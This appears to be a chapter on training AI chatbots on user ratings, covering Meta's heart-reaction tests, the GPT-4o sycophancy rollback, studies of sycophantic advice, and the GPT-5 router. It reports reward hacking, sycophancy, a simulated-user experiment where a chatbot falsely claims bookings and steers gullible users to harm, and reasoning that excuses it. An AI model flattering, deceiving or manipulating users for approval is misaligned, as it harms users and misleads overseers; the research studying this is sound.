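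Two other models scored helpfulness and safety, based on expert annotators' judgements. Their weights were 0.7 and 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live replies that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
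| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The usual rate is 1,000 hearts per million replies, so these gains amount to about 97 and 280 more. The larger gain is much more certain than the smaller one, which has a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent although one person may send many.

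Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because zero has no special meaning on this kind of scale. The usual assumption for models like this one is that annotators prefer a reply that scores *d* points higher with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>). If Meta's scores follow that scale, a drop of 0.25 is a modest loss, with annotators preferring the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time.

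The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, though the length of replies hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart predictor was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone and style. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since people seldom give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract it.

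### Why farewells paid off

In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. People tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so satisfied users often gave them to farewells. The predictor could not account for the fact that earlier replies might have earned the heart. When Meta trained the chatbot on the predictor's scores, the chatbot said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

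A chat assistant's farewell can make satisfied users more likely to react with a heart without increasing the number of satisfied users. Similarly, an eBay seller can raise their score by pestering buyers who haven't left feedback.

At the higher weight, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at the lower weight and classed that version as free of visible reward hacking. But its use of "bye" had nearly tripled, and in one sample it replied to a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

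Farewells explain only a small part of the rise in hearts. At the higher weight, about 20,800 more replies per million contained "bye". If each was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they brought in about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, although some replies closed the conversation without the word "bye". Removing the obvious farewells would therefore leave most of the training's effect in place, including whatever made the replies less helpful.

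### Testing the predictor before and after optimisation

Han and colleagues recommend using the heart predictor, alongside other checks, to screen new models before release. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, they compared the predictor's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in live hearts, and found a correlation of 0.95. However, Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts, so the correlation does not show that the predictor still works when a model is trained to score highly on it.

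Only the two versions trained on hearts provide evidence about that. The average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% and 33%, while live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The predictor overestimated both gains, but chance could explain the differences. At a higher weight, the overestimate might grow. Even a perfect predictor of hearts would not measure whether a reply was true or useful. Han and colleagues report no retention figures for the live test, so we don't know whether the extra hearts brought more people back.

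They propose rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of combining the two objectives in a weighted sum. Suppose the chatbot writes four replies to a vague question, with predicted heart rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, and the last is an unnecessary farewell. Training on hearts alone favours the farewell. If the farewell fell below a minimum helpfulness score and the 3% reply met it, training would favour the 3% reply. A farewell could still be favoured when the user was leaving. They had not yet tried this method, and it depends on the helpfulness model recognising the problem. A flattering reply that annotators also found helpful would still earn the reward.

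### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

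OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of its users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

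An extra signal can have this effect even if nobody changes the primary one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.58. The flattering reply scores higher once thumbs make up more than a third of the total, and at 40% it leads by 0.66 to 0.60.

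OpenAI has not said how much weight it gave the thumbs signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explained the problem more simply, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account includes a test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and they were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in its launch process. It weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and launched the update because users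 had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on users' reactions. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two replies, and patterns of use. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings will reward flattery, and the A/B test will then count it as an improvement. The testers' judgement was less precise, but it didn't depend on users' reactions.

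OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the harm, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to block a launch over problems of behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would:

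- give more weight to hands-on testing
- invite some users to try certain updates early and comment on them
- announce even small updates and describe their known limitations
- revise how it uses feedback, so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

Long-term satisfaction would be a better target, but it is still satisfaction. Someone can remain pleased for months with advice that was wrong.

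### Do people rate flattering advice higher?

The GPT-4o case suggests that users reward sycophancy but can't establish it, because too much changed at once. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past.

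Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher. After the live chat, they rated their likelihood of returning to the chatbot with similar questions 13% higher if it had taken their side. They also had more trust in its competence and its honesty.

People who ask for advice on a quarrel presumably want to understand it better or resolve it, and the sycophantic replies served those aims less well. In the live chat, participants who received them rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 43% to 62% for feeling in the right and 21% to 28% for willingness to repair the relationship. In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

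The evidence of poorer judgement is strongest for the imagined disputes. Cheng and colleagues took these from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases in which the community had judged that the writer was in the wrong. The real conflicts had no outside verdict, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The experiments also measured people's intentions just after they read the replies, not whether they later made peace.

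The critical chatbot was severe, and participants may have disliked being condemned as much as they liked being supported. An earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), includes the instructions for the live chat. One chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. A gentler critic might have been rated higher, but developers who trained a model on ratings like these would still be teaching it to take the user's side.

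Chatbots already did this often. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum, all from writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers think training for immediate satisfaction has probably pushed models in this direction. Their results fit that explanation, but they didn't compare the same model with and without such training.

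### Thumbs-up in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in real use of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They count a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief that they are under surveillance, declaring their partner "toxic", and writing their romantic messages word for word.

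An automated classifier checked 1.5 million conversations and found each severe form of this risk in fewer than one in a thousand. The severe forms were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it wasn't just because people give more generous ratings when they discuss relationships.

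However, users rated whole conversations rather than choosing between two replies to the same message, as they would in an experiment. People who seek validation may also be more likely to press thumbs-up, and users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The data therefore show that users often approved of these conversations, but not that they would have liked more careful replies less.

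The ratings were more informative in the few cases where something had visibly gone wrong. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the conversation, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Many of these last users had already expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Users can mark a chatbot down for harm they have noticed, but someone who believes a false story has no reason to complain. In this respect, chatbot advice is a credence good, like an unnecessary scan. Asking users again later would help only if they had discovered the mistake by then.

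To train a chatbot, companies often first train a preference model, which learns from people's judgements to score replies, and then use its scores as the reward. They don't usually train the chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from samples of increasing size.

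A larger sample gives the preference model more influence. Suppose half of all replies are disempowering. A scorer that always ranks them below other replies will pick one only if every reply in the sample is disempowering, which happens 50% of the time with one reply and 6% of the time with four. A scorer that favours neither kind will pick a disempowering reply 50% of the time, whatever the sample size. Anthropic's preference model behaved much like the second scorer, and the share of disempowering replies did not change substantially.

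This is better than the thumbs data alone would suggest, since the preference model did not favour such replies, though it did little to discourage them. The prompts weren't typical of real use, and the researchers found that their automated grader sometimes classified very similar replies differently.

### How the labs now use this feedback

AI companies still use people's reactions. According to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback still plays a central role in training, although developers now also use artificial examples based on written principles for how a model should behave. OpenAI now measures sycophancy and trains against it directly.

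OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In training it, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and used the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of test conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

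These are large improvements, and the live figures come from a random sample of replies, so they don't depend on which users chose to give feedback. But a sycophancy score is a proxy too. If similar graders judge replies in training and testing, the model may learn to avoid only the forms of flattery those graders detect. Ratings from people who know the right answer, or who have heard the other side of a quarrel, would be a more independent check.

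OpenAI also looks for harms that a thumbs-up would miss. Its GPT-5.1 system card, from November 2025, describes measuring signs of emotional reliance and mental distress in both live conversations and prepared tests. The prepared tests are typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, so they show how a model behaves in near-worst cases. The live measurements show how common a problem is and whether users' behaviour is changing.

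Sharma and colleagues recommend training on users' long-term outcomes and having chatbots occasionally check in with people. Researchers have used simulated users to study how a model might behave if a developer trained it much harder on approval than Meta did, because such an experiment on real users would be hard to justify.

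## Simulated chatbot users: learning to influence the person who rates

A chat assistant can earn a better rating by writing a more useful reply, but also by misleading users or changing what they want. The argument that training on ratings leads to manipulation has three premises:

1. The reward depends on a person's reaction.
2. The system's output can change that reaction without making the person better off.
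3. Training makes a behaviour more common if it raises the reward, whatever the reason.

If all three are true, training will favour manipulation wherever it gets better feedback than honest help. Micah Carroll, a researcher at Berkeley, puts it more strongly in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, saying that such a system has an incentive to get positive feedback "by any means necessary".

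However, a learning system doesn't act on every incentive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive present if a behaviour would raise the system's score, and revealed if the training method would detect this given enough data and capacity. The incentive is pursued only if the system learns the behaviour. A system may fail to learn a behaviour that would raise its score because it never tries it.

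Whether a system learns to influence users can also depend on how many future interactions its training takes into account. Suppose a user clicks on 60% of balanced news articles. They click on an inflammatory one only 40% of the time at first, but seeing it raises their click rate for such articles to 80% after that. A system trained only on the next click will show balanced articles. Over three articles, the balanced ones bring 1.8 clicks on average and the inflammatory ones 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.0, so a system trained on the total will show inflammatory ones. Training only on immediate feedback can still teach a system to tell lies that please the user right away.

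### Why short-sighted training can fail

One seemingly easy safeguard is to train a recommender only on immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next.

| Reward this round | Defects now | Cooperates now |
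|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round, so a learner trained only on current reward should always defect. This earns −0.5 a round, while always cooperating would earn 0. Cooperation represents influencing users, since it lowers the current reward but raises later ones.

Simple learning algorithms almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still trained only on its current reward, but in large populations many now cooperated. Cooperating in one round put a learner in a better position for the next, so cooperators tended to score higher and be copied. Selection therefore favoured actions that paid off in later rounds,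 an incentive the designers had left out of each learner's training.

Another standard algorithm, Q-learning, failed even without this step. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it credited cooperation with points the previous move had earned.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the game after every round. A learner that cooperates loses the half point and moves on, and the learner that replaces it gets the full point. Cooperating therefore no longer helps a learner outscore its rivals. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every round.

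The remedy did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, in which showing an article raised users' interest in its topic and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training predicted clicks more accurately, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and sped up the shift towards a single type of user. In the degenerate loops described earlier, interests could drift as a side effect of recommending what people liked. Here, the training method selected for drift because drift made users easier to predict. The extra drift appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60%, so weaker learners probably couldn't exploit the effect. The researchers built drift into the simulation, so the experiment can show only how much the training method adds.

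### Changing opinions the system cannot see

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that plan ahead. They use the term "user tampering" for when a recommender manipulates users' opinions as part of a strategy to increase later engagement.

Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Clicks therefore depend on opinions that the records don't contain, and a recommended article can change those opinions and so affect later clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical redesign of the records would remove this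 causal path. In their small simulation of political content, a Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarise users early on and then recommend articles that suited their new views.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to measure such changes before launch. Their method learns from data how preferences respond to recommendations, then predicts how a new recommender would shift them. It compares the predicted preferences with those users started with and those they would have developed under random recommendations, both of which are treated as safe reference points. In simulation, training recommenders with a penalty for departing from these reference points kept users' preferences significantly closer to them.

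The method has to assume a model of how preferences lead to choices, and nobody can observe preferences directly to check its estimates. A penalty for changing people's preferences may also discourage good changes, such as when a sound article persuades a reader. Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the system's incentive to change preferences, without rewarding it for keeping them fixed.

### A chatbot trained on simulated thumbs

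Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the argument on chatbots. They had released a first version in 2024, before the GPT-4o update made sycophancy a public issue. Their chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Language models also played the users, in four settings:

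- **Therapy:** users describe a harmful habit, such as drug use or gambling, and like replies that endorse it.
- **Booking:** users ask for a table, room or ticket, but the chatbot's booking tool always fails.
- **Advice:** undecided users ask whether to do something harmful, and those who do it enjoy it and may rate later replies higher.
- **Politics:** users ask questions that reveal their own views.

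In each round, the simulated users scored the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training then made the chatbot more likely to reply as it had in the top group and less likely to reply as it had in the bottom group. The updated chatbot started the next round with new conversations.

At the start, the chatbot behaved almost entirely well, apart from some of its advice. Within a few rounds, it was giving harmful replies in all four settings. It encouraged a chef to take heroin before a critic's visit, and told a transplant patient that missing one dose of anti-rejection medicine wouldn't make much difference.

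| Average rating from simulated users | Before training | After training in that setting |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | 6.76 | 9.62 |

Each conversation lasted only one or two steps, so the training did not have to account for long-term effects. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Training for short-term reward may discourage the slow reshaping of opinions that worried Krueger and colleagues, but it does not protect against flattery or lies that are rewarded immediately.

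### The booking that never happened

Users in the booking setting could not see the chatbot's request to the booking tool or the resulting error message. They tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, the chatbot told a couple that it had reserved an anniversary table at a rooftop restaurant, although the error message had said not to provide false information. In other conversations it questioned whether the user really wanted to go, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

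This result doesn't depend on gullible users. Any sensible person would rather hear that they have a table than that the system is down, and users can't give a lower rating for a failure they can't see. A survey sent the next day would catch the lie, because the couple would discover it at the restaurant, but it would probably miss a user whom the chatbot had talked out of going.

The behaviour also carried over to new settings. When Williams and colleagues tested the chatbot trained only on advice with booking tasks, it consistently claimed, falsely, to have made the bookings. Its average rating on these tasks was 7.68, compared with 2.91 for the original model.

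### Finding the 2%

In the first therapy experiment, every user rewarded the chatbot for endorsing a harmful habit. The researchers considered this unrealistic, so they added users who preferred honest advice. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which described those who rewarded the endorsements as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The researchers call users gameable if the chatbot can get positive feedback from them by harmful means.

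Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful replies while treating the rest properly. In one comparison, two versions of a restaurant owner, whose notes differed only in character traits, asked for help with anger. The chatbot offered to explore the causes with the independent one but told the gullible one to yell at his staff and family more often.

| Average rating in therapy | From gameable users | From other users |
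|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

If the chatbot had to treat all users alike, switching from the original replies to the harmful ones would gain 4.31 points with each gameable user and lose 5.37 with each of the others. The switch would therefore raise the average only if more than about 55% of users were gameable. A chatbot that can recognise gameable users gains from harming them however few they are.

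The harm would also be hard to see in the average rating. These users are only 2% of the total, so the rise in their rating from 4.30 to 6.50 adds just 0.04 points to the average, and most of the overall improvement comes from better replies to everyone else.

In a blog post also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers report that gameable users received almost as much harmful behaviour when they made up 2% of users as when they made up a larger share. They suspect that the number of gameable conversations matters more than the share. If so, a service with hundreds of millions of users might supply enough examples for a model to learn this behaviour even if far fewer than 2% of them were gameable.

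The chatbot could learn to target gameable users even without a description of them as gullible. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, the researchers replaced that description with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the chatbot learned to target the gameable users even faster. When the users' opening messages were identical and there were no notes, the chatbot had to rely on how users responded during the conversation, and it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

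### What filtering and safety training achieved

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into every round of training. Even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harm, but it made the chatbot look safer on a common toxicity test. The test measures the share of prompts for which a model produces at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts. The original model scored 12%. Therapy training with only gameable users raised this to 18%, and adding safety data lowered it to 4%, although the chatbot still encouraged harmful habits. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored 10%, presumably because nothing in the test resembled a gameable user.

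The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often reduced harm, but no version they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from inventing reservations, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. It told one user, who wanted a film festival pass but was worried about subtitles, that reading them could be tiring and that a trailer might be a better start. The filter often missed such replies, even though its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

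The filter caught most of the harmful therapy conversations, yet the chatbot still became harmful. The researchers' post suggests that the chatbot extrapolated from the conversations that passed. A reply that sympathises with a smoker may be harmless and still get a better rating than one that urges them to quit. Training then makes the chatbot more indulgent, and the next round starts from there. By the end, the filter was rejecting nearly all therapy conversations. Removing every harmful example may therefore not be enough if the remaining ratings consistently favour slightly worse replies. A developer could at least treat a rising rejection rate as a reason to stop training.

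Reading the chatbot's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. When the researchers asked it to write out its motives before replying, it occasionally described exploiting the user, but more often it argued that the harmful advice was for the user's good. The chatbot had not been trained with written reasoning.

### How much simulated users can prove

These experiments show what training on ratings can produce, but not how often it happens in practice. The gameable users rewarded endorsement far more consistently than real people would. The booking tool never worked, and in the advice setting harmful choices reliably led to good experiences. Llama also simulated the users in three of the four settings, so the chatbot may partly have learned what Llama rates highly. The choice of chatbot is less of a concern, because Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became harmful.

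Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users would have to respond like this. They point out that people enjoy validation, rate replies before the consequences appear and can't see everything a chatbot does. They add that a few users may reward harmful behaviour on purpose. Repeating the experiment with real users would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human evaluators' judgements led models to mislead people about whether answers were correct.

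Such users plausibly exist, but it is less clear that their ratings would be frequent and consistent enough for a model to learn to identify them during training, or that manipulation would still increase the model's reward when a company also rewards accuracy and safety. Williams and colleagues trained almost entirely on user approval, with only a small penalty for length, and companies have little reason to do the same.

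Evidence from real users in 2025 and 2026 supports parts of the argument. Training Meta's chatbot partly on heart reactions from users had much milder effects than those in the simulations, but hearts never made up most of the reward, and averages over all users could hide harm to a few. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users often approved of potentially disempowering conversations, so some real ratings do push in the direction the simulations assumed. However, Anthropic's preference model did not favour such replies.

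El and Zou (2025) report in *Moloch's Bargain* that misalignment also emerged when language models competed for audiences, which is a related result but not a replication. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with real participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. Taking both measurements before and after training a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would test the argument much more directly than another simulation.

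## The GPT-5 router and Cursor's coding agent: learning from what users do

Video apps added surveys because clicks and watch time were poor evidence of satisfaction. Two AI systems have instead learned partly from what users do. OpenAI's GPT-5 router, which chose a model for each question put to ChatGPT, learned partly from users switching models. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent on how programmers respond to the agent's work. Unlike surveys, this method gets data from nearly every user, and politeness rarely affects whether programmers keep bad code. But people react only to what they notice, and the software has to infer why they reacted.

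### What the router could learn from

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT had a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, for harder ones. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), a router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. OpenAI didn't say how much weight each signal had.

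A switch from the fast model to the reasoning model suggests that the first answer wasn't good enough. Switching takes some effort, so people probably don't do it idly. But most people never switched, and Willison (2025) remarks on how few had used ChatGPT's old model menu to upgrade from GPT-4o. At launch only paying users had the menu, so the router must have learned about switching mainly from them.

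Users also won't switch in response to a mistake they don't notice. Suppose the fast model gets 20% of coding questions and 20% of medical questions wrong. Users notice 80% of the coding errors, because the program crashes, but only 10% of the medical ones. If half of those who notice an error switch, the switch rate is 8% for coding and 1% for medicine. A router trained only on switches would treat coding questions as needing reasoning far more often than medical ones, although the fast model is equally unreliable on both.

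OpenAI doesn't explain how it measured preference rates. If it showed users two answers to the same question, it learned how they reacted to both, whereas a switch between models shows only their reaction to the one the router chose. But users can still prefer an answer that is wrong but confident and well formatted, or one that flatters them. OpenAI acknowledges in the same announcement that making a model less sycophantic can lower user satisfaction.

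Measured correctness is the only one of these signals that doesn't depend on the user's reaction. It requires questions with answers that somebody can check, such as a sum or a program with tests, so it is little help with a letter of condolence. It also doesn't measure how long the user waits, so a router trained on correctness alone would use the reasoning model for the slightest gain in accuracy, even if the user had to wait several minutes.

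### More reasoning, then less

Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. Because these are shares of users, one question sent to a reasoning model was enough to count someone for that day. The router made many of these choices, so the rise isn't good evidence that users wanted more reasoning, though it did matter for costs. Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025) reports that Altman was explaining why OpenAI had raised its limits on reasoning, which he said would require "capacity trade-offs" elsewhere.

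The launch annoyed many users, who lost their favourite models and felt they had lost control. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that OpenAI also had to fix faulty routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman that perfecting a router could be as hard as building a recommender system like Amazon's. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, OpenAI soon let users choose a mode manually, though Altman still expected most to want the automatic setting.

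OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record how it gradually withdrew automatic routing:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2025 | Users can choose Auto, Fast or Thinking |
| 17 September 2025 | After complaints about waiting, paying users can set the thinking time, and the default for Plus becomes shorter |
| 11 December 2025 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends for free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan |
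| 10 January 2026 | OpenAI shortens the standard thinking time because it "observed users prefer faster responses" |
| 17 March 2026 | Automatic switching becomes an option in the model menu's settings for paying users |
| August 2026 | Free and Go users get a Think button for harder questions |
| 14 September 2026 | Automatic switching ends for Plus and Pro subscribers, except for safety |

By late 2026, users on all these plans had to ask for more reasoning themselves. In 2025, OpenAI had planned to merge its fast and reasoning models into one, and it has largely done so. OpenAI says GPT-6 Sol powers every level of reasoning in the business version of ChatGPT, from Instant to Extra High. But the user chooses the level, a decision the router was supposed to make.

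### Preference, impatience or cost

OpenAI said in its release note that it ended automatic switching for free users "to maximize choice". That reason doesn't explain much, because those users could still choose Thinking but lost the automatic option. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, OpenAI also said that user feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily active users, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The Decoder adds that reasoning is expensive and that OpenAI was already spending heavily.

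Free users may have been better off with fast answers, if most of their questions were easy. Or they may have got better answers from the reasoning model but disliked waiting for them. OpenAI may also have wanted to save money. More than one of these explanations can be true, and the fall in daily users is consistent with each of the first two.

An experiment could separate the effects of answer quality and waiting time by varying them independently. In this invented example, OpenAI randomly assigns users to four groups and measures the share who return the next day.

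| | Short wait | Long wait |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model's answer | 50% | 46% |
| Reasoning model's answer | 52% | 48% |

The full table shows that people slightly prefer the reasoned answers, but their dislike of the wait outweighs that preference. In ordinary use, they get either the fast answer quickly (50%) or the reasoned answer slowly (48%), so the reasoning itself appears to drive them away. If they preferred the fast model's answers regardless of speed, the figure for reasoned answers with a short wait would be below 50%.

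OpenAI could easily create the slow version of the fast answer by adding a delay. For the quick version of the reasoned answer, it could prepare answers to common questions in advance. ChatGPT already has a feature called Fast answers for questions to which it has a high-confidence answer ready. Questions with prepared answers are probably easier than most, so the test would understate what reasoning adds. OpenAI would also need to check how many answers were right, because people may return even after a quick answer that was wrong.

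Only OpenAI's internal figures could show how much cost mattered. In August 2026 OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats but didn't bring back automatic switching, and a month later it ended automatic switching for most paying users too. This is only weak evidence that cost wasn't the whole explanation, because a Think button costs little to offer if hardly anyone presses it, and use of the old model menu suggests that few will.

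Until the withdrawal, the router had also forwarded free users' conversations that showed signs of distress to models better equipped for them. OpenAI justified ending this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on safety tests. OpenAI kept automatic switching for safety for Plus and Pro subscribers, presumably because users' preferences are a poor guide in those cases.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

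The router only chose between models, whereas Cursor uses behaviour to change the model itself. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company trains Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands for a programmer. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, so they also train on real users. Each cycle takes about five hours:

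1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, from users' work with the current version of Composer.
2. It converts users' responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has got significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version, and the cycle starts again.

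Because of this speed, nearly all the behaviour that Cursor rewards or penalises comes from the version it is training. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor reports that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Faster responses may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

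An edit that stays is better evidence than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has to keep working with the code. But an edit may also stay because nobody has found its fault. Suppose users keep 80 of every 100 edits, and 10 of those 80 contain a hidden bug. After retraining, they keep 82, of which 13 contain one. The share of edits that stay has risen by 2.5%, but the number of sound edits has fallen from 70 to 69. If Cursor's rewards also depend on whether edits stay, as seems likely, the A/B test would miss the same problem as the training, much as OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o did.

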